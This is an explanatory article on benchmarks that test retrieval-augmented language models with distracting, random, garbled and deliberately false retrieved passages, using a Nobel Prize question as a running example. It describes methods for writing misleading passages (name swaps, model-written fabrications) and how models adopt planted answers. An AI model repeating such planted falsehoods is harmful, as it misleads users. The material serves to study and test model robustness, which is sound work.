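# Testing How Language Models Respond to Relevant, Noisy and Misleading Retrieved Passages

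## What does a test with bad retrieved passages consist of?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question from a prompt that includes passages found by a search system. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting one word or word fragment at a time, and the prompt is the text it receives before it starts. Companies use RAG when answers depend on recent events or private documents that were not in the model's training data. The answer then depends on passages that may be irrelevant or wrong. Several research groups have built benchmarks that deliberately put such passages in the prompt and measure how the answers change.

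### From question to answer

*The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) divides a RAG system into a retriever, which searches, and a generator, the language model that writes the answer. Before the system receives any questions, its builders cut the corpus, the text to be searched, into passages. Cuconasu and colleagues cut the English Wikipedia of December 2018 into about 21 million passages of 100 words each. A neural network called an encoder then converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.

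When a question q arrives, an encoder converts it as well, and the retriever gives every passage d a score. The usual score is the dot product of the two vectors:

s(q, d) = vector(q) · vector(d)

The system keeps the k passages with the highest scores (the top-k). *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) sets k to 3, while *RAGStress* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) sets it to 5. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) adds a step that is increasingly common in industry, in which a second model, the reranker, compares each candidate passage with the question and reorders the list before the final selection. Software then combines an instruction, the selected passages and the question into a single prompt, and the language model generates the answer.

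The score measures how similar a passage is to the question, and no step in this procedure checks that the passage is true or contains the answer. A news report on the 2021 Nobel Prize in Literature contains almost every word of a question about the 2022 prize, so it will score well. A retriever set to return five passages will normally return five, even if the corpus holds no good ones.

### Bad passages without an attacker

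Leung and colleagues collected errors from a working system. They excluded attacks and faulty source documents but still found many errors. In one case, a company report stated that Sunrise Holidays had introduced an online booking platform in April 2019, but the software had split the document just after that sentence. The passage that reached the model began with the launch of "this user-friendly platform", without specifying what kind of platform it was. In another, the passage explaining why the Philippines has so many typhoons referred only to "the country", and the retriever scored it too low to return it. In a third, the question was about the finances of two companies, but all the top-ranked passages concerned only one of them.

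How often a retrieved passage lacks the answer depends on the search engine and the questions. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) cites a figure of about 70% for a commercial search engine, from Wang and colleagues' 2025 work on a system called Astute RAG.

The corpus can also be flawed. Yang and colleagues list data-entry mistakes, conflicting versions of the same document, misread characters in scanned pages, and old text that nobody has deleted. Documents retrieved from the open web can also contradict one another. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) surveys earlier work on contradictions that arise because some documents are out of date, because the question is ambiguous, or because people disagree about the answer.

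A search can return a misleading passage even when nobody has tampered with the index. Google's *AI Overviews*, a blog post from May 2024, explains how one of the company's AI-written search summaries answered the question "How many rocks should I eat?" from a satirical article. Hardly anyone had written seriously on the subject, a gap Google calls a "data void", and a geological software company had republished the satire on its website.

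### What a controlled test changes and what it holds fixed

M(q, D, I) is the answer that a model M gives to a question q when its prompt contains the passages D and the instruction I. M includes the settings for generating text, such as the maximum reply length and the randomness. D is an ordered list because reordering the passages changes the prompt. *The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues, 2026), for instance, distinguishes prompts in which the passage with the answer is next to the question, in the middle of the other passages, or farthest from the question. The instruction also affects which information the model may use. Fasolino's instruction permits answers only from the supplied context and gives a fixed phrase for cases where the context is not enough, while another instruction might let the model use whatever it can recall.

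A controlled test holds M, q and I fixed and replaces the original list of passages, D, with a corrupted list, D′. The experimenter compares M(q, D, I) with M(q, D′, I) over many questions. Apart from random variation in generation, any difference must come from the passages. Fasolino's experiment does this by rewriting passages after the retriever has chosen them and before the software assembles the prompt, so the corruption cannot affect which passages the retriever picks.

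In a test of a whole system, by contrast, the passages are the output of a search. In the notation of Yang and colleagues, D = R(q, K), where R is the retriever and K the corpus (they call it the knowledge base), and the answer becomes M(q, R(q, K), I). Suppose someone adds a false article about the 2022 Nobel Prize to K. The article may score too low to enter the top five, in which case the answer stays the same and the experimenter learns nothing about how the model handles false text. Or it may score high enough to push the one correct report out of the top five. A wrong answer could then be due to the presence of the false passage or the absence of the true one.

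*RAGStress* falls between these two designs. Yang and colleagues keep clean and corrupted versions of every document in one index and filter each search to one type, such as documents with subtle factual errors. The retriever and index stay the same, but each condition runs a new search, so corruption can still change which documents are retrieved. Yang and colleagues therefore also record how often a search returns nothing.

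The better design depends on the purpose of the test. A company that wants to know how its product will behave after somebody edits the company wiki has to test the whole system, because the retriever may filter out damaged passages or return a disproportionate number of them. A controlled test isolates the model's part but doesn't show how often a real search would return the passages in D′.

### One question and four passages

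*Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) illustrates its benchmark, RGB, with the question "Who was awarded the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature?" The correct answer is Annie Ernaux (press release, *The Nobel Prize in Literature 2022*, 2022). Abdulrazak Gurnah won the year before (*The Nobel Prize in Literature 2021*, 2021). Four short passages are enough to create all the usual test conditions.

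| Type | Passage | Answer it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | On 6 October 2022 the Swedish Academy gave the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature to the French author Annie Ernaux. | Annie Ernaux |
| Distracting | On 7 October 2021 the Swedish Academy gave the 2021 Nobel Prize in Literature to the novelist Abdulrazak Gurnah, a native of Zanzibar. | None, though a careless reader might take Gurnah |
| Random | Han Solo won his spaceship, the Millennium Falcon, from Lando Calrissian in a card game. | None |
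| False | On 6 October 2022 the Swedish Academy gave the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature to the South Korean author Han Kang. | Han Kang |

A gold passage is the passage known to contain the correct answer and the evidence for it. Other passages in the corpus may also contain the answer. Cuconasu and colleagues call all of these passages "relevant" and use "gold" only for the one the dataset's makers attached to the question.

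A distracting passage is on the topic of the question but does not contain the answer. Cuconasu and colleagues give the example of a question about the colour of Napoleon's horse and a passage about the colour of Joséphine's horse. Some papers call such passages hard negatives, and Chen and colleagues call them noisy documents. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) notes that "hard negative" and "distracting" have slightly different origins. A hard negative is a passage that looks relevant to the ranking system, whereas distraction concerns the model that writes the answer.

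A random passage is drawn from the corpus without regard to the question. A false passage, which many papers call counterfactual, is fluent and on topic but asserts a wrong answer. There are several ways to make one, and the simplest is to swap one name for another.

The first three labels describe how a passage relates to a question, so the same text can change its label when the question changes. The sentence about Gurnah would be the gold passage for a question about the 2021 prize. The sentence about the Millennium Falcon paraphrases a gold passage that Cuconasu and colleagues use with a question about the ship's previous owner.

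The false passage names Han Kang because she won the prize in 2024, which makes her a plausible answer, and because the distracting passage names someone else. If the false passage also named Gurnah, an experimenter who put both passages in one prompt could not tell whether the answer "Gurnah" came from the false passage or from the model confusing the years.

### What each condition can reveal

In the closed-book condition, the model gets the same question with no passages. This measures parametric knowledge, or what the model can answer from its training alone. Chen and colleagues took most of their questions from the latest news so that the models of 2023 would have to rely on the passages. The 2022 prize is no longer news, and a current model will probably name Ernaux without any passages, so its correct answer with the gold passage is weak evidence that it used the passage. If a model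 fails closed-book and succeeds with the gold passage, the passage very likely made the difference.

In the closed-book condition, Fasolino gives the model a different instruction, because an instruction to answer only from the supplied passages makes no sense without passages. The closed-book answer is therefore M(q, ∅, I′). Both the passages and the instruction have changed, so comparisons with this condition are a little less exact than comparisons among the others.

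The clean condition is the baseline and uses only correct passages, in the simplest case just the gold passage. Because it contains no bad passages, a failure here means that the model had trouble extracting the answer or following the instruction, or that the scoring rule rejected a good answer.

In the noisy condition, the prompt mixes correct passages with unhelpful ones. The dose is the number or share of corrupted passages in the prompt, which here means the unhelpful ones. If the prompt contains one gold passage and four reports on earlier prizes, the dose is four, or 0.8. If the model then answers "Gurnah", it probably drew on the 2021 report and matched the prize but not the year. Random passages serve as a comparison because they lengthen the prompt and change the gold passage's position as distracting ones do, but they don't contain a plausible wrong answer. If four passages about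 spaceships did as much harm as four about earlier laureates, the amount of text would be a more likely cause than confusion between similar facts.

Experimenters can also remove the gold passage and leave only distracting or random ones. The prompt then doesn't contain the answer, and the test shows whether the model abstains, answers "Annie Ernaux" from parametric knowledge, or gives an unsupported name.

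The adversarial condition uses passages chosen or written to produce a wrong answer. Most are false passages, but a distracting passage also counts if the experimenter picked it because it misleads the model. If the prompt contains only the false passage and the model can name Ernaux closed-book, the passage conflicts with the model's parametric knowledge, and the answer shows which one it followed. A model that cannot name her has no such conflict. When it answers "Han Kang", it is doing what the instruction asks, and it would be odd to count this as the same failure. If the prompt contains both the gold and the false passage, the conflict is within D, and even a model with no prior knowledge of the prize might detect it.

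### Words for the answers

Abstention is a reply in which the model declines to answer, for example because the passages are insufficient. Adoption is a reply that repeats the false value planted in a passage, here "Han Kang". Fasolino scores the two separately because a model may quote the planted name and add that the context does not settle the matter, which counts as both.

The flip rate, which Fasolino calls the fooled rate, is the share of questions answered correctly with clean passages that are no longer answered correctly after corruption. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly with gold passages, and 20 of those 80 answers stop being correct when false passages replace the gold ones. The flip rate is 20/80, or 25%. If 12 of the 20 new replies repeat the planted value and the other eight abstain, adoption among the 80 questions is only 12/80, or 15%. The flip rate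 counts both kinds of reply, although "fooled" describes the 12 much better than the eight abstentions.

An answer is faithful if it agrees with the supplied passages, whether or not they are true. If the model is given only the false passage, the answer "Han Kang" is faithful but wrong, while "Annie Ernaux" is correct but unfaithful.

The word "relevant" is also ambiguous. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Sufficient Context* that in earlier studies it could mean anything from sharing a topic with the question to containing the answer. They propose asking instead if the context is sufficient, meaning that it allows a plausible, definite answer, even a false one. By this definition, the false passage about Han Kang is sufficient context for the Nobel question, while the accurate report about Gurnah is not.

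## How are irrelevant, distracting and false passages made?

A reader can check the four Nobel passages by eye, but a benchmark needs thousands, so researchers produce them with software. Every method sometimes yields a passage that does not fit its label. A supposedly distracting passage may contain the answer, or a false one may contradict itself. These mistakes distort the scores. For example, a model that finds "Annie Ernaux" in a passage labelled useless will look robust to useless passages, even though it took the answer from that passage.

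### Passages taken from the corpus

The simplest method is random sampling. For the Nobel question, a program picks any passage from Wikipedia, which will nearly always be unrelated, such as one about the Millennium Falcon. *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training* (Fang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) instead picks at random from the passages that the retriever found for other questions. This carries a small risk of picking a distracting passage instead of an irrelevant one, because datasets often contain related questions. If one of them asks about the 2021 literature prize, the passage picked for the 2022 question could be the report on Gurnah.

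*RouteDRAG* (2026), which tests a system for answering questions about long documents, samples distractors from documents other than the one the question is about. If the system retrieves K pieces of text, the experimenters append ρK irrelevant pieces, rounded down, with ρ between 0 and 0.5. They keep all the original results, so the noise cannot displace the evidence. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) also used fixed rules and a language model to check its random documents for the questions and related information, and found none. But most of the distractors in its benchmark are longer than 12,000 tokens (words or word fragments), so a drop in accuracy could come from the prompt's length as well as its content.

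Experimenters usually get distracting passages by running the search, setting aside the gold passages and keeping the highest-ranked of the rest. *Tackling the Inherent Difficulty of Noise Filtering in RAG* (2026) takes the first three retrieved documents outside the gold set. For the Nobel question, this method would probably select the 2021 report, but it could also select a passage that contains the answer and isn't marked as gold, such as an article on French literature that mentions Ernaux's prize.

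A common safeguard is to discard any passage that contains the answer string, here "Annie Ernaux". This wrongly keeps "The 2022 prize went to the author of *The Years*", from which a model that knows who wrote the book can work out the answer. It also wrongly discards "Annie Ernaux was born in Lillebonne", which doesn't mention the prize and would make a good distractor.

In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated how often passages labelled irrelevant are actually relevant. They examined collections used to train retrievers, which contain hard negatives of this kind. GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper model, screened the passages, and the stronger GPT-4o re-examined the cases it flagged. In Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries that many RAG tests reuse, 19,199 of 58,568 training questions (about a third) had at least one "negative" that GPT-4o judged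 relevant. For HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article, the share was below 6%. Each question comes with many negatives, so any single negative is much less likely to be relevant. The estimate also depends on which model does the judging, as GPT-4o-mini had flagged 32,184 of the Natural Questions items.

*NOVA* (2026) divides distracting passages more finely, by whether they match the question's entity, relation or theme. In the Nobel example, these might be a passage on Ernaux's childhood, the report on Gurnah's prize and a history of the Swedish Academy. Amiraz and colleagues select passages by how strongly they distract a model, regardless of their rank in the search results.

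### Distracting passages written to order

A corpus may contain nothing close enough to the gold passage to confuse a model. *Toward Robust RALMs* (Park and Lee, 2024), a paper on retrieval-augmented language models (RALMs), describes GenADV, a procedure that writes a distractor from only the question and its answer. One of the paper's examples is the question of who got the first Nobel Prize in Physics.

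1. GPT-3.5 turns the question and answer into a statement that Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen received the first Nobel Prize in Physics. Software marks the named entities, such as people and prizes, and discards statements with fewer than two. If the only entity were Röntgen, replacing it would probably create a rival answer.
2. GPT-3.5 replaces the entities with similar ones, producing "Jesse Douglas was the first recipient of the Fields Medal". The program rejects the new sentence if it contains the correct answer, or if its cosine similarity to the original is 0.8 or higher. Cosine similarity measures how closely the vectors of two texts point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1.
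3. GPT-3.5 expands the sentence into a passage about Douglas, and the program again rejects any text that contains the correct answer.

For a question about the 2022 literature prize, the result might be a passage about Geetanjali Shree winning the International Booker Prize that year. Park and Lee call such passages adversarial, but they are distracting rather than false because they contain no answer to the question.

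The second step is easy to get wrong. "Han Kang won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature" passes the string test because it does not contain Ernaux's name. Only the similarity threshold can keep this false statement out of the distracting condition. But the same threshold may also reject a sentence saying that Gurnah won the 2021 prize, which is worded almost identically and is the kind of distractor the evaluation needs.

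Park and Lee inserted each passage at a random place among the top five search results and counted how many previously correct answers stayed correct. With Gemma, a small Google model, 84% stayed correct on Natural Questions. For every model and dataset, the GenADV passage did more harm than a random passage or the sixth-ranked search result. On Natural Questions, the sixth-ranked result did more harm than a random passage in five of seven models.

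### Swapped names, numbers and dates

In a swap, a program replaces the answer in a gold passage with another answer of the same type. Longpre and colleagues introduced this method in 2021, and Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023) used it in *Why So Gullible?* to study retrieved documents that all look relevant but contradict one another. Earlier work had mostly sorted retrieved documents into relevant and irrelevant ones.

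Hong and colleagues' software first labels the answer as a person, organisation, location, date or number. It then replaces the answer in the retrieved documents with a random entity that has the same label, so Michael Jordan might become Kobe Bryant. The method cannot handle other kinds of answers, which ruled out 1,322 of the 3,610 Natural Questions test items. When the researchers set the probability of corruption to 30%, 50% and 75%, only about 15%, 25% and 35% of the documents changed, because roughly half contained no answer that the software could replace. They reported these lower percentages in their results.

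Swapping the name in the gold passage about Ernaux gives "the French author Han Kang", which keeps Ernaux's nationality. Hong and colleagues found such mismatches in 27.5% of swapped documents. In one, Patrick Denham replaces Roy Raymond as the founder of Victoria's Secret, but the passage still mentions "his wife Gaye Raymond". A model may reject such a passage because of the inconsistency, even if it has no information about the company. Occasionally a swap leaves the passage true, as when "Mark Twain" replaces "Samuel Clemens".

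If a program changes both mentions of 2022 in the gold passage to 2021, the passage becomes false but still contains the name Ernaux. A string test will therefore count it as containing the answer, even though the passage is no longer about the prize in the question.

Fang and colleagues combined random sampling, high-ranked passages and answer swaps in a benchmark called RAG-Bench. For each question in three datasets, a retriever found ten Wikipedia passages. The researchers kept only questions for which at least two of the ten contained the correct answer ("gold passages"), so that they could corrupt one and leave the other intact. Each question had four conditions. One used a gold passage alone, and the other three added one passage to it: the most relevant passage without the answer ("relevant noise"), a passage retrieved for another question ("irrelevant noise"), or a gold passage with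 the answer swapped ("counterfactual noise"). The test set has 1,000 questions from each dataset.

Requiring two gold passages removed about half of the Natural Questions test set. Search works well for the remaining questions, and Wikipedia gives their answers repeatedly, so models may know a larger share of these answers from training than they would in an unfiltered set.

Every noisy prompt in RAG-Bench contains one more passage than the clean prompt, and adding a passage can lower accuracy even when it is irrelevant. LLaMA2-7B, a small model from Meta, matched the reference answer exactly on 51.8% of questions with the gold passage alone. Its score fell to 42.9% with an added irrelevant passage, 39.7% with a relevant one and 38.4% with a counterfactual one. The drop with an irrelevant passage was thus about two thirds as large as the drop with a counterfactual one. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) lost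 almost nothing with an irrelevant passage (60.5% to 60.3%) but fell to 54.6% with a counterfactual one, so the false content is the more likely cause of its drop.

The more recent *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a different benchmark from Yang and colleagues' *RAGStress*, controls the swap more tightly. The researchers choose one wrong answer of the right type for each question before testing any model. The clean and edited passages differ only in the assertion that contains the answer. To test whether the position of this assertion matters, the researchers move the whole sentence to the beginning, middle or end of the passage and keep the other documents in place. If the wrong answer to the Nobel question is Han Kang, every model is shown that same false answer, and the researchers can count how often each model repeats it.

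### Negation

A negated gold passage would say that the Swedish Academy did *not* give the 2022 prize to Annie Ernaux. This removes the support for the correct answer without suggesting a wrong one. Because the passage still contains Ernaux's name, a model that answers "Annie Ernaux" may have recalled the fact or copied the name while overlooking the "not", and the answer alone is not enough to tell which.

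Negation works better for questions with two possible answers, because negating one gives the other. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (2025) makes counterfactual versions of true-or-false questions by inverting the answer.

### False passages written by a language model

To avoid the faults of swapped names, Hong and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite documents for a second dataset, MacNoise. The instructions required the new text to answer the question, keep roughly the original length and stop supporting the original answer. GPT-4 could replace names, rewrite the passage or negate a sentence. The researchers checked a sample from 64 questions by hand and found no mismatches between the false answer and the surrounding text. Nearly half of the rewrites made small local edits, and about a fifth changed most of the document. Others added sentences to justify the false answer. The documents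 grew by about a sixth, despite the instruction about length.

These rewrites misled GPT-3.5 more than swaps did. On 256 questions from Natural Questions, it scored 50.4% with unaltered documents. With 35% of the documents corrupted, it scored 22.7% under swaps and 16.0% under rewrites. FiD, a much smaller model that the researchers trained for the task, scored about 28% with both kinds, so the rewrites were not harder for every model. The rewrites are more consistent than swaps, but they also add justifications and use GPT-4's style, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences.

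Another approach is to write the false passage from scratch. In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, GPT-4o invents a wrong answer and then, in the same session, writes a background reference that supports it. For the Nobel question, it might write an encyclopedia entry on Han Kang's 2022 prize, with a plausible account of the Academy's reasons. The researchers made 29,000 validated examples this way for $77.83.

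Models may favor a passage written this way over the true one for reasons unrelated to its claim. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) gave models two passages per question, one from Wikipedia and one written by a language model, in cases where only one led to the correct answer. GPT-4 answered 763 questions from Natural Questions correctly when given only the Wikipedia passage. When it also saw a passage it had written itself that led to a wrong answer, it answered only 17.7% of them correctly. The researchers kept the average difference in length between the passages below 3% and shuffled their order.

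They traced the preference to the generated passages being more similar to the question and being complete, whereas the software had cut the Wikipedia passages out of longer articles. Models also preferred passages written by other models, though usually less strongly than their own. Agreement with parametric knowledge did not explain the result, because the preference persisted when the generated passage conflicted with the model's unaided answer.

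In contrast, *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) found that GPT showed no significant preference for model-written passages when the prompt stressed how suitable a passage was for answering the question. Judging suitability is a different task from answering with two conflicting passages in the prompt, so both results may be correct. A benchmark can reduce the problem by using the same model to write both the true and false passages. The articles on Han Kang and Ernaux would then be similar in style and completeness.

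Even well-written fabrications differ from much of the misleading text that people publish. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (2025) focuses on documents that contain partial truths but mislead through selective framing or omission.

### Garbled text and typos

Some tests damage the form of a passage instead of its content. A program can shuffle the words, string random words together, or delete and swap letters. The benchmark NoiserBench includes such noise. Mild damage imitates scanning errors and typos. In the Nobel example, the gold passage might read "the Frecnh author Annie Ernuax".

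The main risk of adding spelling errors to a passage is that they corrupt the answer. A model that copies the misspelled name "Ernuax" has read the passage correctly but will fail an exact-match test. Heavier damage may make the name unrecognisable, in which case the test measures how the model handles missing evidence rather than noisy text. Protecting the answer from edits avoids both problems, but the name then stands out as the only clean text in the passage. Misspelled words also tend to break into more tokens, which lengthens the prompt.

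### Checking the results

An entailment model offers one automatic check. It reads two texts and estimates the probability that the first implies the second. Let d be the false passage and h the statement "Han Kang won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature". The benchmark's builders keep d only if

P(d implies h) ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold such as 0.8. For a distracting passage they reverse the test: they put Ernaux's name in h and discard the passage if the probability is high. This can catch paraphrases that a string test would miss, although it will recognise "the author of *The Years*" only if the entailment model can connect the book with Ernaux. A strict threshold also has a cost. It favours passages that state the falsehood bluntly, and these may affect models differently from the vaguer errors it removes.

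Besides distractors, Park and Lee made false passages by replacing the answer with a similar name of the same type and having a language model write a supporting text. To exclude aliases, they used only names whose vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.8 or less with the original. Similarity is only an indirect test of whether two names refer to the same thing. The filter might miss "Mark Twain" as an alias of "Samuel Clemens", because the names share no words, and might reject a different person with the same surname. A list of known aliases would be safer where one exists.

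Their results also show why passages must be labeled correctly. On Natural Questions, Gemma kept 84% of its correct answers when a distracting passage was added, but only 58% when a false one was added. If false passages were mislabeled as distracting, distracting passages would seem considerably more harmful than they are.

Language models can check passages generated by other models or by themselves. In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, GPT-4o reviewed each false answer and its supporting reference in a new session, and approved 97.9% of the free-form examples and 95.5% of the true-or-false ones. A new session removes the influence of the earlier conversation, but the same model may still miss its own mistakes.

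Lee and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write distractors for questions in areas such as mathematics and science. For the retrieval tasks, they used hard negatives already in the datasets. To remove distractors that could help with the answer, a model checked first that each one left the correct answer unchanged, and then that it did not state or imply that answer. The two checks removed 2.7% of the samples. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also one of the models tested, so its scores may partly reflect familiarity with its own writing.

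This check is based on what a distractor contains. If builders instead discarded every distractor that raised a model's accuracy, they would bias the benchmark. By chance alone, some harmless passages will appear to help and others will appear to hurt, so removing only those that appear to help would leave a set that seems harmful on average.

Automatic checks are usually judged against human reviewers. *ARHN* (2026) compared the labels of three Qwen3 models with those of two people, who examined 500 pairs of questions and hard negatives and settled their disagreements by discussion. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0.31 for the smallest model to 0.37 for the largest. The sample favoured difficult cases, since every question had at least one passage that a model had relabelled, but these are also the cases in which a builder most needs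 a reliable check.

Zhou and colleagues had six annotators review 1,000 of their edited passages. Two people judged each edit independently, and a third resolved disagreements. An edit had to support the intended wrong answer, preserve the relation in the question, read fluently and not reveal the correct answer. Overall, 88.1% passed, with a low of 86.0% for HotpotQA. None of these criteria directly covers whether the rest of the passage fits the new name, so "the French author Han Kang" might still pass.

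The review also let them measure how much the faulty edits affected their main comparison, between an instruction to trust the documents and one that let the model prefer its own knowledge. Across all the reviewed edits, the model adopted the wrong answer 12.3 percentage points more often when told to trust the documents. With only the approved edits, the difference was 12.8 points, so the faulty edits had slightly weakened the measured effect.

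## What should a model answer when the passages are useless or false?

Suppose a prompt contains the question about the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature and only the false passage about Han Kang. The model can use the passage and answer "Han Kang", ignore it and answer "Annie Ernaux" from parametric knowledge, abstain, or contradict the passage by saying it is wrong and naming Ernaux. Benchmarks differ in which of these replies they credit.

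The right reply depends partly on the instruction. For a model that knows who won in 2022, three common instructions lead to different answers:

| Instruction | Only the report on Gurnah's 2021 prize | Only the false passage about Han Kang |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only from the passages | Abstain | "Han Kang" |
| Use the passages and your own knowledge | "Annie Ernaux" | "Annie Ernaux" |
| Answer from the passages and report any factual errors | Abstain | Report the error and name Ernaux |

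For a model that doesn't know the winner, "Han Kang" is a reasonable answer to the second instruction as well.

The right answer also depends on the purpose of the test. A lawyer who asks for the delivery date in a contract wants the date in the contract, even if it looks odd. A newspaper that answers readers' questions does not want to repeat a mistake because a search returned it. Engineers comparing two retrievers may prefer a model that follows its passages without question, because its answers then depend on what each retriever found.

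Small changes in wording can change the kind of reply a model gives. In *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues used prompting alone to make models follow the context more closely, both when it conflicted with what the models knew and when the models should have abstained. One of their methods presents the passage as a narrator's statement and asks for the narrator's opinion.

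### RGB

The Nobel question comes from RGB, a benchmark that set a pattern for many later ones. Chen and colleagues had ChatGPT turn recent news articles into questions and answers, then checked them by hand. For each question, they fetched ten web pages through Google's search interface, cut the text into pieces of up to 300 tokens, and kept the 30 pieces that best matched the question. They labelled a piece positive if it contained the answer and negative otherwise. RGB has 600 base questions, half in English and half in Chinese. Another 200 questions require facts from several documents, and 200 more test how models handle false passages.

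Each prompt contains five passages. In the noise test, zero to four of them are noisy, and a reply is correct if it contains the exact reference answer. In English, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) scored 96.33% with no noisy passages, 94.67% with one, 94.00% with two, 90.00% with three and 76.00% with four. ChatGLM2-6B, a small Chinese model, fell from 91.33% to 57.33% over the same range.

More than two thirds of ChatGPT's loss of accuracy came with the fourth noisy passage. Since the total stays at five, each noisy passage replaces a positive one, and at 80% noise only one passage contains the answer. The model therefore has more text to confuse it and fewer chances to find the answer, and RGB's design does not separate these two causes.

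Confusion seems to have caused some of the wrong answers. When asked for the name of Apple's headset, ChatGLM2-6B answered "Apple Reality Pro", a name from articles speculating about the product before its launch, although another passage had the right name, Vision Pro. It also gave Tesla's automotive revenue for a quarter ($16.86 billion) when the question was about total revenue ($18.76 billion). Questions that needed several documents were much harder. ChatGPT answered only 55% of the English ones correctly with no noisy passages, and 34% when two of the five passages were noisy.

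To test abstention, Chen and colleagues gave the model five negative passages and told it to reply with a fixed sentence about insufficient information. ChatGPT produced that sentence for 24.67% of the 300 English questions. When ChatGPT also judged the responses and counted any wording that declined to answer, the figure rose to 45%, a difference of 61 questions.

The scoring method also changed the ranking. By exact match, Qwen-7B-Chat abstained most often, at 31.00%, ahead of ChatGPT. According to the judge, ChatGPT abstained most often, followed by ChatGLM2-6B and then Qwen-7B-Chat. ChatGLM2-6B's rate was 10.33% by exact match and 41.33% according to the judge. Exact matching measured how well a model could reproduce the expected refusal sentence as much as whether it declined.

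To test the effect of false passages, Chen and colleagues needed questions the models could already answer, so they had ChatGPT generate questions and answers from its own knowledge. They then altered the answers in the retrieved documents by hand. ChatGPT answered 89% of the English questions correctly with no documents and 9% with the false ones. On the Chinese questions, its accuracy fell from 91% to 17%.

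The model had been warned that the documents might contain factual errors, and told to report any it found and give the correct answer. According to the judge, ChatGPT reported errors in only 7% of the English cases. With 100 English questions, the published correction rate of 57.14% represents four corrections out of only seven detected errors.

RGB's instruction is also ambiguous in this case. The model is told to decline when the documents do not contain the answer, and to point out errors when they conflict with the facts. Five documents that all name the wrong winner meet both conditions. A model that declined would be following part of the instruction, but RGB would count its reply as inaccurate, just as it would if the model repeated the false name. Accuracy fell from 89% to 9%, but neither the 80-point drop nor the 91% of replies not counted as accurate measures how often the model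 adopted the false answer.

### A rerun on a later model

The original study tested models from 2023, which newer ones have long since replaced. In *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph*, Amamou, Gagnon and colleagues (2026) ran RGB on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Their baseline figures for GPT-3.5 are mostly identical to those from 2023, so the new evidence is in the GPT-4o-mini results.

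Noise that had lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by about 20 points did not lower GPT-4o-mini's. On questions requiring several documents, GPT-4o-mini scored 82% without noise and 80% when two of the five passages were noisy. With false passages, it answered 71% of the questions correctly, compared with 96% when it had no passages.

Better reading and better memory may each explain part of this improvement. Amamou and colleagues credit the newer model's parametric knowledge, and RGB's news questions are now old enough that the model may have learned the answers in training. The same knowledge can lower the model's score on the abstention test, where a correct answer from memory counts as a failure to decline. Chen's group also corrected some of RGB's answers and removed mislabelled documents in March 2024, which makes comparisons between results from before and after that date less certain.

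Amamou and colleagues then converted the passages into a knowledge graph, a network of the people, things and relationships that a language model extracts from the text. When the passages were false, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy with these graphs was 11.11% under an adapted version of RGB's instruction, 0% under an instruction to use only external knowledge, and 35.35% under an instruction to combine external and internal knowledge. Changing the format, with little change to the instruction, thus lowered accuracy by about 60 points. Among the graph versions, changing the instruction alone made a difference of up to 35 points.

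It may have made a larger one, because the figures for the combined instruction are inconsistent. They imply that the model detected every error and corrected about 86% of them, which should have produced an accuracy far above 35%. The 0% is easier to interpret. A model told to use only external knowledge should never give the true answer when that knowledge is false, so an accuracy of 0% may mean that the model followed the instruction.

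Abstention remained poor in every version. When no passage had the answer, GPT-4o-mini declined to answer in 42.66% of cases under the external-only instruction and 12.66% under the graph software's default instruction.

### Truth or faithfulness

Chen and colleagues had doubts about their false-passage test because it expects the model to correct the documents. They note that this contradicts the assumption behind retrieval, which is that the model lacks knowledge and the documents supply it. They kept the test anyway because the internet contains so much false news.

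One view is that an answer should be true. A user who receives "Han Kang" has received wrong information, whichever component caused it. The other view is that the model should report what the passages contain, and someone else is responsible for their quality. A model that silently overrides its documents is hard to use when its training data may be out of date, or when the documents describe a private matter that the training data doesn't cover. The user also cannot tell that the answer did not come from the documents.

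In *FaithEval*, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2024) expect the model to follow the passage even when it is false. They took multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, picked one of the wrong options at random, and had GPT-4o write several paragraphs of invented evidence for it. One question asks why a tree branch floats on water, and the invented text says that wood is magnetic, citing early Scandinavian shipbuilders as support. The prompt asks for an answer using only the information in the context, and the reference answer is the false option.

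Without any context, GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the questions correctly. With the invented context, it scored 47.5%. Ming and colleagues describe this as a sharp decline and a failure of faithfulness, since people found the expected answer in 95% of a sample. But the first score counts true answers and the second counts false ones, so the difference between them does not measure lost ability.

It helps to write T for the share of replies that give the true answer, A for the share that adopt the planted one, and O for all others, including abstentions. Then

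T + A + O = 1

RGB reports how often a model gives the true answer (T), and FaithEval reports how often it adopts the passage's false answer (A). ChatGPT's T was 9%, so it adopted the false answer at most 91% of the time. GPT-4o's A was 47.5%, so it gave the true answer at most 52.5% of the time. A model that always adopted the false answer would score 0% on T and 100% on A. Publishing all three shares would let readers apply either standard.

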